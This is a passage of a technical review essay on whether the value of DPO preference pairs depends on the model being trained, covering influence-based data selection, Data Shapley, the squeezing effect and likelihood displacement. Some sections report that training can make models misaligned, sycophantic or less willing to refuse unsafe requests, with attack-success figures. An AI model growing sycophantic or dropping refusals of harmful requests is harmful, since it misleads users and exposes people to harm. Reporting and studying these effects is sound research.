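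Even when scores are unreliable, pairs with high scores have above-average true influence on average. In the same example, a pair observed two units above the mean has an expected true influence one unit above it, and a pair observed at the mean has an expected true influence at the mean. Label noise therefore doesn't show that middling pairs are worth more, because it gives no reason why high true influence would be bad. Consistent biases in GPT-4's labels can't explain the rising test loss either, because GPT-4 also labeled the test pairs. Random errors in the validation labels could explain some of the rise.

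The probing experiment gives good reason to drop the pairs with the lowest influence but weaker reason to drop those with the highest. This matters for the argument about model dependence because the upper cutoff affects many pairs. It may exclude different high-influence pairs for two models even though both would benefit from training on all of them.

### How far the selections differ

Zhang and colleagues point out that the TIF criterion depends on the current model, and take this to suggest that the value of preference pairs does too. But any score computed from a model's gradients will vary with the model, even if every model gained from the same pairs, because no two models have the same gradients and each score contains some error. Researchers would need to measure how much the scores vary, and whether the variation corresponds to different results after training.

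To measure the variation, Zhang and colleagues compared the selections for five models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three Pythia models with 2.8 billion, 1.4 billion and 410 million parameters. They used the overlap coefficient, which is the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection. They report that the coefficient varies across model pairings and is higher within the Pythia family than between families.

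Large selections share many pairs by chance, so a raw overlap is easy to misread. The selections for the three largest models each contain 64% of the training data. If two models chose their 64% at random, the expected overlap would be 0.64. Even if they disagreed as much as possible, the overlap would be 0.44, because two sets of that size must share at least 28% of the data. An overlap of 0.82 would be halfway between chance and complete agreement, and 23% of the pairs would still be in one selection but not the other. The chance level is 0.64 for nine of the ten pairings. It is 0.56 for Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-410M, which have smaller selections of 52% and 56%.

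Some of the disagreement must also come from error in the selections. For the larger models, Zhang and colleagues approximated TIF with LossDiff-IRM, which takes less computation. For the two small models in the probing experiment, they compared the approximate selection with the exact one for the same model at the same stage of training, and the overlap was between 0.66 and 0.78. With that much error, the approximate selections for two models could be quite different even if both models needed the same data. A useful baseline would be the overlap between selections for one model trained twice with different random seeds.

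The higher overlap within the Pythia family is more informative. Random error would not make overlap higher within a family, so the result suggests that the selections reflect something real about the models. However, Zhang and colleagues updated all the parameters of the Pythia models with a learning rate of 0.0000005, while for Llama and Qwen they trained a small set of added parameters with a learning rate of 0.0002. The Pythia selections might overlap more because the models share an architecture and pretraining, or because the researchers trained them the same way.

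*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) gives some reason for caution about assuming that models from the same family respond alike to training data. It used influence estimates to find which examples of bad advice do most to make a model misaligned (prone to harmful behaviour). These were ordinary training examples rather than preference pairs. The most and least influential examples differed between models, as Zhang and colleagues would expect, but there was no clear evidence that models from the same family agreed more. According to the paper, this may be an artefact of how influence is computed, since only retraining, which takes a lot of compute, could reveal the true effect of each example. Every model became misaligned on the datasets studied, so the data as a whole had the same kind of effect on all of them, even though the rankings of single examples differed.

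### One filter applied to two models

A fixed selection of data that helps one model and hurts another would be stronger evidence for the claim. Zhang and colleagues cite such a case. As a baseline, they kept the 64% of pairs with the best GPT-4 score gaps, regardless of the model being trained. Compared with training on all the data, DPO on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 73.75% to 80.31% but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's from 62.14% to 52.19%. Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts, so the table includes the other two benchmarks and the other training method. It shows the change in win rate, in percentage points, from training on the GPT-4-filtered pairs instead of all the data.

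| | UltraFeedback test (1,000 prompts) | AlpacaEval (805 prompts) | Vicuna-Bench (80 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | +3.0 | +2.7 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DPO | +0.8 | 0.0 | −10.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SLiC | +4.9 | +0.8 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SLiC | +0.4 | +3.9 | +3.7 |

The contrast on Vicuna-Bench reversed when SLiC replaced DPO, with the filter hurting Llama and helping Qwen. On the two larger benchmarks, the filter helped or made no difference in all eight comparisons. With DPO, it also helped the three Pythia models or left them about the same on every benchmark.

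With 80 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 60% is about 5 points if each prompt counts as a simple win or loss, so a change of 10 points between two runs is not very surprising. Other results for Qwen confirm that this benchmark is unstable. When Zhang and colleagues added the 12,227 validation pairs, which come from the same source, to the full training set, Qwen's win rate with DPO fell from 62.14% to 52.50%. That drop is nearly the same as the one after GPT-4 filtering, but it is weak evidence that the additional pairs were bad for Qwen in particular. The judge also graded each answer separately on a scale from 1 to 10, and Qwen's average grade on Vicuna-Bench rose slightly after filtering, from 8.21 to 8.28.

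This experiment therefore gives little evidence that the same selection helps one model and harms another, though it does suggest that models can gain different amounts from it. With DPO, the filter added about 3 points for Llama on the two larger benchmarks and less than 1 for Qwen. This may be partly because preference training of any kind changed Qwen less. Training on the full data took Llama from 50% to about 78% against its own SFT version, while Qwen only reached 61% to 64%.

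### Training on the pairs that the selection dropped

If LossDiff-IRM drops pairs because they are bad for a particular model, training that model on only the dropped pairs should give poor results. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base with both DPO and SLiC. Training on only the dropped pairs gave an average win rate of 58.3% over the three benchmarks, compared with 67.2% for training on all the data, a difference of about 9 points (Zhang and colleagues give the fall as 12.59%, relative to the full-data rate). The dropped pairs did worse than the full data in 11 of the 12 comparisons.

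The dropped set is smaller than the full set, at roughly 17,600 pairs, but size doesn't explain the result. In the same paper, models trained on only the 12,227 validation pairs, a random sample balanced by GPT-4 score gap, averaged 67.5%. They did about as well as models trained on the full data, and beat models trained on the larger dropped set in all 12 comparisons. The dropped pairs are therefore less useful to these two models than ordinary pairs.

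However, a model trained only on the dropped pairs still beat its SFT version in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Qwen with DPO on Vicuna-Bench, at 46.88%. For Llama with DPO on AlpacaEval, training on the dropped pairs alone produced a win rate of 61.2%, yet removing them from the full data raised the win rate from 78.4% to 87.1%. Both results are possible because a pair's leave-one-out effect depends on the rest of the training set. The dropped pairs are better than no preference training but worse than the pairs that were kept. Zhang and colleagues write that a pair may harm a model, and their experiments mostly support this in the weaker sense that adding such pairs to better ones lowers performance.

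The group average may also hide much variety. The selection removes the pairs with the highest and lowest scores, so the dropped set should include both pairs that oppose the validation direction and pairs that follow it very closely. Only the opposing pairs would be harmful in the sense of the original influence function.

More importantly, the test does not show that value depends on the model. Llama trained on the pairs dropped for Llama, and Qwen on those dropped for Qwen. If some pairs are simply bad, because of a wrong label or an impossible prompt, both selections could drop them and both models would do badly on them. Training Llama on the pairs chosen for Qwen, and vice versa, would help separate the two explanations. If value depends strongly on the model, each should do clearly better with its own selection. Zhang and colleagues report no such run, so the disagreement between selections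 shows only that the pairs' scores differ between models.

### Influence in other preference datasets

A score computed from one model's gradients can still identify a fault in the data. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, or 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree too readily. They trained a Llama-3-8B reward model on the pairs and computed each pair's influence on a validation set in which the chosen responses were good but short, or helpful without flattery. The influence scores identified the flipped labels better than GPT-4o did.

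Min and colleagues also applied the method to the original, unflipped labels. Annotators checked 100 pairs that it flagged as harmful and judged 47 to be mislabeled. Those labels would presumably be wrong for any model, so much of what influence detects may be shared between models. The other 53 pairs could be false alarms or pairs with sound labels that were bad for this reward model, and the human check can't distinguish between the two.

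The validation set had a large effect on what counted as harmful. A pair that rewards a long answer looks harmful when the validation set contains short answers, but might look useful if it contained detailed explanations. So a pair's value can change with the goal even when the model stays the same. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, show that training on one dataset can help with one goal and hurt others. They trained Llama-7B and three Pythia models on about 100,000 conversations from Anthropic-HH and tested them on five aspects of trustworthiness. On average, the share of wrong actions that the models failed to recognize as wrong fell from 56.8% to 40.3% after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But the models also became less truthful, agreed with more stereotypes and leaked more private information.

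Li and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate how much the training data contributed to each change. For DPO and truthfulness, the average score was 0.025 for Pythia-6.9B and −0.018 for Llama-7B. These scores measure how far the average training pair pushed the model in the direction of the change that took place, whether that change was good or bad. Li and colleagues explain that a small or negative average usually means that a few pairs caused most of the change. Two models can therefore have scores of opposite sign even if training made both of them less truthful.

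## The view that quality has a shared part and a model-specific part

Pairs with flipped labels are probably bad for any model, yet the same correctly labeled code pairs made Llama, but not Qwen, worse at science questions. Both make sense if training value has one part that all models share and another that differs between them. Zhang and colleagues come close to this position. They call quality "inherently a property of the model" in their abstract, but write in the introduction that it is "also" one, which allows for the data to matter too.

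On this intermediate view, the value of a preference pair depends on the model, the training method and the goal, much as the benefit of a medicine depends on the patient, the dose and the illness. Some pairs may still help nearly every model, just as some medicines help nearly everyone who takes them.

### Earlier attempts to value data

Researchers were already studying what a training example is worth before DPO existed, mostly for classifiers. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, wanted a fair way to pay people, such as patients, for their data. They point out that an example's value depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the rest of the training data. A patient's record might be more valuable for training a logistic regression than a neural network. Its value might also change if the goal is to predict the age at which heart disease begins instead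 of whether it occurs.

Their measure, Data Shapley, comes from a rule in game theory for dividing a team's winnings. They set three conditions. An example that never changes performance gets a value of zero, two examples that always contribute equally get equal values, and if performance is a sum of several scores, an example's value is the sum of its values for each score. Only one formula meets all three, up to a constant:

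value of i = (1/n) × sum over S of [ perf(S with i) − perf(S) ] / (number of subsets the size of S)

Here n is the number of examples, S runs over every subset of the examples other than i, and perf(S) is the performance of a model trained on S. The formula averages the improvement from adding example i over all subsets of each size, then over all sizes.

Suppose a dataset has two examples that teach the same thing, and training on either one or both raises accuracy by 6 points. Leave-one-out gives each example a value of zero, because removing it doesn't lower accuracy. Data Shapley averages the 6 points an example adds when it is alone and the 0 it adds when the other is already there, so each gets a value of 3. A large dataset has far too many subsets to try, so Ghorbani and Zou add the examples one at a time in random order, retrain after each addition, and average each example's effect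 on accuracy over many such orders.

Ghorbani and Zou treat the resulting values as a sign of quality. In three datasets, each with its own model, mislabeled examples were among those with the lowest values. Leave-one-out found the errors reasonably well for a logistic regression, but no better than random inspection for the other two models. But a low value did not always mean an error. In data from 22 British health centers, the records from Nottingham had a clearly negative value for predicting colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the data as a whole, but in Nottingham the diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. They suspect that this kind of difference explains the negative value. If so, the Nottingham records could all have been accurate and still have made the model worse at this task.

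*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) describes Data Shapley as an increasingly standard tool for evaluating data quality, especially in healthcare. This use goes beyond Data Shapley's definition, since a value computed with one model may not hold for another. It is reasonable in practice only if much of the data's value is the same across models.

A related line of work measures difficulty instead of value. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, define it relative to a family of models, V. Encrypting a film review doesn't remove the information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but a model that can't decrypt the text can't use that information. To measure how much a model can use, they fine-tune one copy on inputs with their labels and another on the same labels with empty inputs. For an example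 with input x and correct label y, they then compute

PVI = log₂ p(y given x) − log₂ p(y given an empty input)

PVI stands for pointwise V-information, and a higher value means an easier example. If there are three equally common labels, the copy without inputs gives each a probability of 1/3. If the other copy gives the correct label 0.9, the PVI is log₂(0.9 × 3), or about 1.4 bits. If it gives the correct label only 0.05, the PVI is about −2.7 bits, and the model would have done better to ignore the input. The average PVI over held-out examples is the V-usable information of the dataset:

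usable information = H(label) − H(label given input)

Each H is the average of −log₂ of the probability that the best model in the family gives to the correct label, with one H for predictions made without the input and the other for predictions made with it.

Largely the same examples were hard for different models in SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation in PVI between models was above 0.80. It was between 0.40 and 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of sentences labeled by whether they are grammatical.

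Some of this disagreement is noise from training. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the same model, BERT, on SNLI with different random seeds, the correlations between runs were about 0.87 or higher. If two models are both this noisy, a correlation of 0.80 between them would be about 0.80 / 0.87 = 0.92 without the noise. So nearly the same SNLI examples were hard for the different models. Ethayarajh and colleagues also attribute the lower correlations on CoLA to noise, because its sentences contain less usable information. Comparing runs with different seeds on CoLA would show how much of the disagreement there comes from differences between models rather than from noise.

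Examples that are hard for two models may not be equally useful for training both. Some of the hardest examples were mislabeled, including one in SNLI where "The woman is not laughing" was labeled as following from a description of a woman laughing. Others may be labeled correctly, and these could be hard for both models even though only the stronger one can learn from them.

*LAVA* (Just, Kang and colleagues, 2023) treats dependence on a learning algorithm as a drawback, because people often have to buy or price data before anyone has chosen a model. Its method therefore compares the training data with a validation set, using the Wasserstein distance. This distance measures the least total change needed to make one dataset's distribution match the other's. Changing an example counts for more when its input changes more, or when the inputs in its old and new classes differ more. An example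 has a low value if giving it more weight would increase the distance.

Just and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions,

validation loss ≤ training loss + k × ε × distance + error term

where k limits how fast the loss can change as predictions change, and ε limits how fast the model's predictions can change as its input changes. The error term is small if similar inputs nearly always have the same label. The distance is the same for every model, but ε and the training loss are not, and the actual validation loss can be anywhere below the limit. Two models could therefore do better with different training sets without violating the bound.

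Just and colleagues tested the method by adding faults to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When they added strong noise to 12,500 of the 50,000 training images, all the noisy images were among the 15,000 that the method ranked lowest. When they put deer in the truck class, about 94% of the first 500 images flagged were deer. Cats in the dog class were harder to find, at about 46%. The method detected bad data better than influence functions did. Just and colleagues conclude that changes in model performance are a suboptimal guide to bad data, partly because training is random and models tolerate some errors.

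These faults would probably harm most image classifiers, so the tests concern the shared part of value. If the result also holds for preference pairs, an outside score could be the best way to find pairs that are bad for every model, even if part of their value depends on the model. But Just and colleagues left language data to future work, and their method still needs a validation set to represent the goal and a neural network to convert images into features.

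### Splitting value into four parts

*A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020) makes Data Shapley less dependent on one particular dataset by averaging an example's value over many datasets drawn from the same source. Averaging a pair's value over many models isolates the shared part in the same way. For a fixed training method and goal, statisticians would write

value = average + pair effect + model effect + interaction

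The overall average is taken over all pairs and models. The pair effect is a pair's average over the models minus the overall average, and the model effect is a model's average over the pairs minus the overall average. The interaction is how much better or worse a pair is for one model than the other terms predict.

Take four invented pairs and two models.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Pair effect | Interaction for A | Interaction for B |
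|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Pair 2 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Pair 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Pair 4 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

The overall average and each model's average are 0, so there is no model effect. The squares of the eight values add up to 52. The pair effects, counted once for each model, account for 2 × (9 + 9) = 36 of this, or 69%, and the interaction accounts for the other 16. Quality therefore seems to belong mostly to the data. But it is also correct to call quality a property of the model in the sense Zhang and colleagues mean, because two of the four pairs help one model and harm the other.

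The 69% also makes the shared part look larger than it is. If there is no model effect, the values vary equally for each of m models, and every two models correlate at r, the pair effect explains a share of

[1 + (m − 1) × r] / m

In the example, r is 10/26, or about 0.38, and the formula gives a share of 69%. With 20 models and the same correlation, the share would be about 42%. If the two models' values were unrelated, the share would still be 50%, because each model contributes half of every pair's average. A share computed from two or three models should therefore be compared with 1/m, not with zero.

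### What a borrowed selection is worth

Now assume that values add up, so that a training set is worth the sum of its pairs.

| Training set | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| All four pairs | 0 | 0 |
| A's best two (pairs 1 and 2) | 5 | 1 |
| B's best two (pairs 1 and 3) | 1 | 5 |
| Pair 1 only | 3 | 3 |

Model B does better with A's selection than with the full data because A's selection leaves out pair 4, which harms both models. Removing pair 4 gains B 3 points, which outweighs the 2 points B loses without pair 3. But A's selection is still worth 4 points less to B than B's own, because it contains pair 2 (worth −2 to B) instead of pair 3 (worth 2).

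A rule that measured the pair effects perfectly would keep pair 1, drop pair 4 and have no basis for choosing between the other two. If it kept only pair 1, B would get 3, which is more than it gets from A's selection. Scores from another model also include that model's interaction, which doesn't help B and can make its selection worse. Averaging scores over several models would cancel some of that interaction.

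*BLADE* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 33.8 on mathematics tests after training on all the candidate text, 37.2 with a smaller model's selection and 43.8 with its own. Zhang and colleagues' results with outside filters also fit. After DPO on all the data, Pythia-2.8B had a win rate of 70.5% on the UltraFeedback test prompts. A random 64% of the pairs gave 68.3%, the same number chosen by an outside reward model gave 75.7%, and the selection made for Pythia-2.8B itself gave 79.6%. The gain from 75.7% to 79.6% doesn't have to come from a model-specific part, because the selection made for Pythia-2.8B also used the validation pairs and may simply have measured the shared part better than the reward model did.

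A selection rule can include a term for each part. *Data-DPO* (2026) combines the preferences of the model to be trained with an outside quality score and a term that rewards diversity. In a test on Vision-Flan, a set of instructions about images, the rule still clearly beat random selection when a different model supplied the quality scores. This could mean both scorers measure the same shared part, or that the quality score contributes little to the rule.

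In practice, the value of a training set isn't exactly the sum of its pairs' values. If it were, a pair would make the same difference to every training set, and leave-one-out and Data Shapley would always agree. What a model learns from different pairs often overlaps, so another pair may make up for one that a borrowed selection leaves out. The gap in value between a borrowed selection and a model's own may then be smaller than the difference between their sums.

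### Which differences change the ranking

For any one model, the difference in value between two pairs is

difference in value = difference in pair effects + difference in interactions

The average and the model effect cancel because they are the same for both pairs. Without interaction, the pairs would be in the same order for every model. With interaction, the order changes only if the difference in interactions outweighs the difference in pair effects. Pair 2 has much lower quality for model B than for model A, but it ranks below pair 1 for both.

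A pair can help one model and harm another even when the ranking of pairs is the same for both. Suppose three pairs have effects of 3, 0 and −3, and the model effects are 1 for A and −1 for B, with no interaction. The pairs are then worth 4, 1 and −2 for A, and 2, −1 and −4 for B. The order is the same, but the middle pair helps A and harms B. Zhang and colleagues' claim that a pair may benefit one model and harm another could therefore be true even if one ranking worked for every model. Each team would only need to choose its own cutoff. The addition problem may be such a case, if the order of the pairs is the same for the 7-billion and 14-billion models and only the point where harm begins differs. If the interaction is large enough to change the order, each model needs its own ranking, not just its own cutoff.

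Researchers have to train each model several times to find out which situation holds. With only one run per model, they would count any error in a pair's value as part of the interaction between the pair and the model.

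## Why the same pair can move two models differently

The same preference pair can move two models differently because its DPO update depends on the probabilities each model gives to the two responses and on how each model represents them internally. Some of the resulting differences follow directly from the DPO formulas. The evidence for others comes from a handful of experiments, few of which trained two models on the same pairs.

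### The strength and direction of an update

With the constant β included, the weight of a pair in the DPO update is β × (1 − σ(margin)). For β = 0.1, this gives:

| Margin | 1 − σ(margin) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.0982 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

If two partly trained models have margins of −4 and 4 for the same pair, its weight is about 55 times as large in the first model as in the second. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

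The weight differs less between models when β is small. A margin of 4 at β = 0.1 means the gap between the two log-probabilities has moved by 40 in favor of the chosen response. At β = 0.01, the value that Gao and colleagues use, the same movement gives a margin of only 0.4, so 1 − σ(margin) is still 0.40.

This mechanism is certain because it is part of the DPO formula, but it can't explain much alone. The weight is always positive, so it changes the size of a pair's update but not its direction. The weight is also the same for every pair and every model at the first step, which is why Zhang and colleagues train a model briefly, for example for one epoch, before using its margins to select pairs. Any difference between models at the first step must come from the gradients themselves.

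Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive how one small step on a training example changes a model's predictions for another input:

change in log-probabilities ≈ −learning rate × A × K × G

G is the difference between the model's prediction and the target for the training example. K is the product of the gradients for the two inputs, and measures how similarly the model treats them. A depends on the model's current predictions for the other input, and accounts for the requirement that probabilities sum to one. In a network that reads handwritten digits, for example, a training step on an image of a 4 also makes the answer "4" more likely for images of a 9, because K is large for the two shapes.

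All three terms depend on the model, so two models can generalize differently from the same pair. Ren and Sutherland found that their language models treated all text written by ChatGPT as similar, regardless of its meaning. A model that grouped texts by meaning would presumably learn something different from a pair of ChatGPT responses. The formula is accurate for small steps, but applying it to a whole training run requires the similarities to stay fairly stable, which Ren and Sutherland checked in their experiments with digits and with language models.

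### Pushing down an unlikely response

Each DPO update lowers the probability of the rejected response. Ren and Sutherland show that most of the lost probability goes to whatever output was already the most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. It comes from the softmax, the function that language models use to turn token scores into probabilities. A step that lowers one token's probability also raises the score of each other token in proportion to that token's current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

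The table follows one such step, with a learning rate of 1, in two invented models that choose between the same four tokens.

| Token | Model A before | Model A after | Model B before | Model B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rejected | 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Model A already gave the rejected token little probability, so the step makes only the first token more likely. The second and third tokens become less likely even though the step did not target them. In model B, the rejected token was likely, and the step makes no other token less likely. If the second token is the best answer, the same step makes model A worse and model B better.

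The example leaves out DPO's upward push on the chosen response. If both responses are single tokens and the scores can change freely, that push cancels the squeezing exactly. In longer responses, the upward and downward pushes act after different preceding words, so they needn't cancel. Ren and Sutherland prove the squeezing effect for logistic regression and acknowledge that it can be more complicated in practice.

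To look for it in language models, they trained four Pythia models (410 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and two small Qwen models on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH or UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of many kinds of response. During DPO, the chosen responses, the rejected ones and rephrasings of both all became less likely, but the combined log-probability of the most likely token at each position rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. Supervised fine-tuning had produced a smaller rise, from −130 to −90, for the chosen responses it trained on.

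The trends were similar in all the models, so squeezing seems to be a general feature of off-policy DPO. The models differ in which responses start out unlikely and which output is most likely. Two results link the strength of the effect to the starting model. After longer supervised fine-tuning, which concentrates a model's predictions on fewer outputs, DPO made the tracked responses fall further in probability. Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned a model on both the chosen and the rejected responses, which made the rejected ones more likely before DPO and weakened the squeezing. After four epochs of the same DPO training, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a normally fine-tuned one in 69% of comparisons, and Claude did so in 60%. Before DPO, both figures were 47%. The same pairs therefore improved one starting model more than the other, although the extra fine-tuning may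 have helped in other ways.

DPO's weight gives little protection against squeezing because it depends on how far the model has moved from its reference model, so a rejected response that was very unlikely from the start gets the same initial weight as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, attributes the squeezing effect to such "easy negatives" and argues that the weight often fails to suppress their gradients. The problem grows during training because, as *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out, DPO itself makes rejected responses less and less likely. However, according to *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), making rejected responses less likely may partly explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning.

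### When the chosen response loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call a fall in the chosen response's probability "likelihood displacement" (*Unintentional Unalignment*, 2024). They call it benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

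In their simplest experiment, they trained each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. When "Yes" was chosen over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.77 in Gemma-2B, from 0.96 to 0.27 in OLMo-1B and from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B. (These are the largest falls during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.) Variants such as a lower-case "yes" gained probability, so the drop was mostly harmless. But when "No" was chosen over "Never", forms of "Yes" gained, which is the opposite of what the pair was meant to teach. The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 in OLMo-1B and from 0.65 to 0.44 in Gemma-2B, so the same pair moved both models in the wrong direction but by different amounts.

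The explanation lies in how a model scores tokens. It condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and multiplies this by another list for each token, the token's unembedding. Training on a one-token pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction

unembedding of chosen token − unembedding of rejected token

and any token whose unembedding points that way gains. Suppose the unembeddings are (−3, 0) for "No", (−4, 1) for "Never" and (3, 0) for "Yes". The direction is then (1, −1), and its products with the three tokens are −3, −5 and 3. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. In a second model that differs only in having (−3, 1) for "Never", the direction is (0, −1) and the products are 0, −1 and 0. "Yes" then gains nothing on "No". A small difference in how two models represent one word can decide whether the pair does harm.

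For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a measure of how similarly a model represents the two responses. They call it the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score:

CHES = a · b − a · a

Here a is the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position in the chosen response, and b is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score predicts more displacement. The derivation is approximate because it assumes training can change each hidden embedding freely and replaces a set of varying coefficients with ones. Razin and colleagues tested the score by training three models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores. In each model, the sets with higher scores produced more displacement. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

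CHES is computed from the model's own representations, but part of what it measures is probably common to all models. Pairs with high scores often have a rejected response that is longer than the chosen one, and which response is longer hardly depends on the model. In Llama-3-8B, more than 99% of the products between hidden embeddings are positive, so a longer rejected response adds more positive terms to the score.

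Razin and colleagues then showed that displacement can make models refuse unsafe requests less often. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two responses per request to unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A judge model marked each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were always preferred to non-refusals. If both responses were of the same type, a reward model chose between them. Training on these pairs should have made the models refuse more often, but the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar falls on test requests.

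For over 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, so DPO was lowering the probability of one refusal relative to another. Choosing at random between responses of the same type gave similar results, so the reward model's preferences among refusals did not explain the drop in refusal rates. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, training raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% also raised them, but when more pairs were kept, the rates fell again.

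As with the code pairs, the labels were mostly reasonable and training still did harm. But the experiment is only limited evidence that a pair's value depends on the model. Each model trained on its own responses, so the experiment did not compare two models on the same pairs. Both models also got worse. High-scoring pairs tended to have two refusals or two non-refusals. Someone could find these pairs with an outside judge, and they might be bad for most models that already refuse most requests.

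### Who wrote the responses

Squeezing is a reason to prefer on-policy pairs, because a model usually gives its own responses a fairly high probability. But the refusal experiment shows that such pairs aren't always safe, and other results show they aren't always better. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained five models on UltraFeedback's responses and, separately, on each model's own responses to the same prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. The last column shows how often PairRM, which labeled all the pairs, ranked the model's own responses above UltraFeedback's before training.

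| Model | Before DPO | After UltraFeedback pairs | After own pairs | Own response preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 | 62% |
| Zephyr-7B (SFT) | 8.1 | 20.8 | 13.7 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4 | 7.2 | 4.9 | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 23% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 22% |

Llama gained three times as much from its own responses as from UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own. The differences for the other three models are small and could partly be noise. Using the last column to choose a model's own responses only when they are better than the dataset's would have picked the better source in all five cases. That fits Geng and colleagues' finding that the quality of the chosen response matters up to about the level of the model being trained.

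Variety seems to matter as well as quality. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr on pairs written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. When training started from the SFT model, these pairs added only 5.4 points, while UltraFeedback's added 12.7. After a first round on UltraFeedback's pairs, the order reversed, with Llama's pairs adding 8.6 points and a second round of UltraFeedback's adding 3.0. Sun and colleagues infer that alignment has two stages, in which a model first needs varied responses to learn what people prefer and then good responses to refine what it writes.

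This test is some of the strongest evidence that the value of preference data depends on the model, because the text came from the same two outside sources and only the state of the model changed. But it involved a single model, and the second round of UltraFeedback pairs may have added little because the model had already learned much the same thing from the first. The two-stage account also has exceptions. After a first round on its own responses, Zephyr should have been in the second stage, but UltraFeedback's pairs still helped it more than its own did. When Llama was trained with SLiC instead of DPO, its win rate collapsed to 12.7% after a round on UltraFeedback's responses followed by a round on its own.

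The source of the responses matters differently in safety training. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, trained six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on preference pairs for 10,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. They sent each model 100 harmful requests and had GPT-4o rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5. The attack success rate is the share of answers that scored 5. The table shows four of the seven ways they built the pairs.

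| Source of the pair | Average attack success rate | Range over the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst of the model's own responses | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Original dataset with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
| GPT-4o's response chosen, own response rejected | 54% | 30–66% |

A model's own responses gave the lowest rate in all six cases, and GPT-4o's gave the highest of these four. Yet when Wang and colleagues used the same methods to build pairs from UltraFeedback prompts, the average scores on five general benchmarks differed by at most two points.

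Wang and colleagues think that the models learned to recognize GPT-4o's style instead of what makes an answer safe. A simple classifier could separate GPT-4o's responses from a model's own almost perfectly, and the DPO loss on these pairs dropped to near zero within a few steps. A loss near zero means a large margin and therefore a tiny weight, so the pairs would have stopped changing the model much before it learned about safety. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has found the stylistic cue. When Wang and colleagues matched response lengths, removed odd formatting or matched relevance to the prompt, the attack success rate stayed between 49% and 60% for one set of models trained on mixed pairs.

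A model may not need to train on its own responses. The original dataset, whose responses all come from versions of one model, Alpaca, did much better than the pairs with GPT-4o. Perhaps the two responses in a pair only need to come from similar sources. Training each model on pairs written entirely by one of the others would test this, but none of the seven methods does so. The advantage of a model's own responses also depends on the measure. Under a cruder measure, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, responses from the pool of 11 models did at least as well as a model's own for all six models trained.

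Wang and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Razin and colleagues, who found harm when the two responses were too similar. Both could be right if a good safety pair contrasts a refusal with a harmful answer but keeps the style the same. Whether a pair has that contrast depends mostly on its text, but whether the styles match depends more on the model being trained if that model wrote one of the responses.

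### What the model already knows

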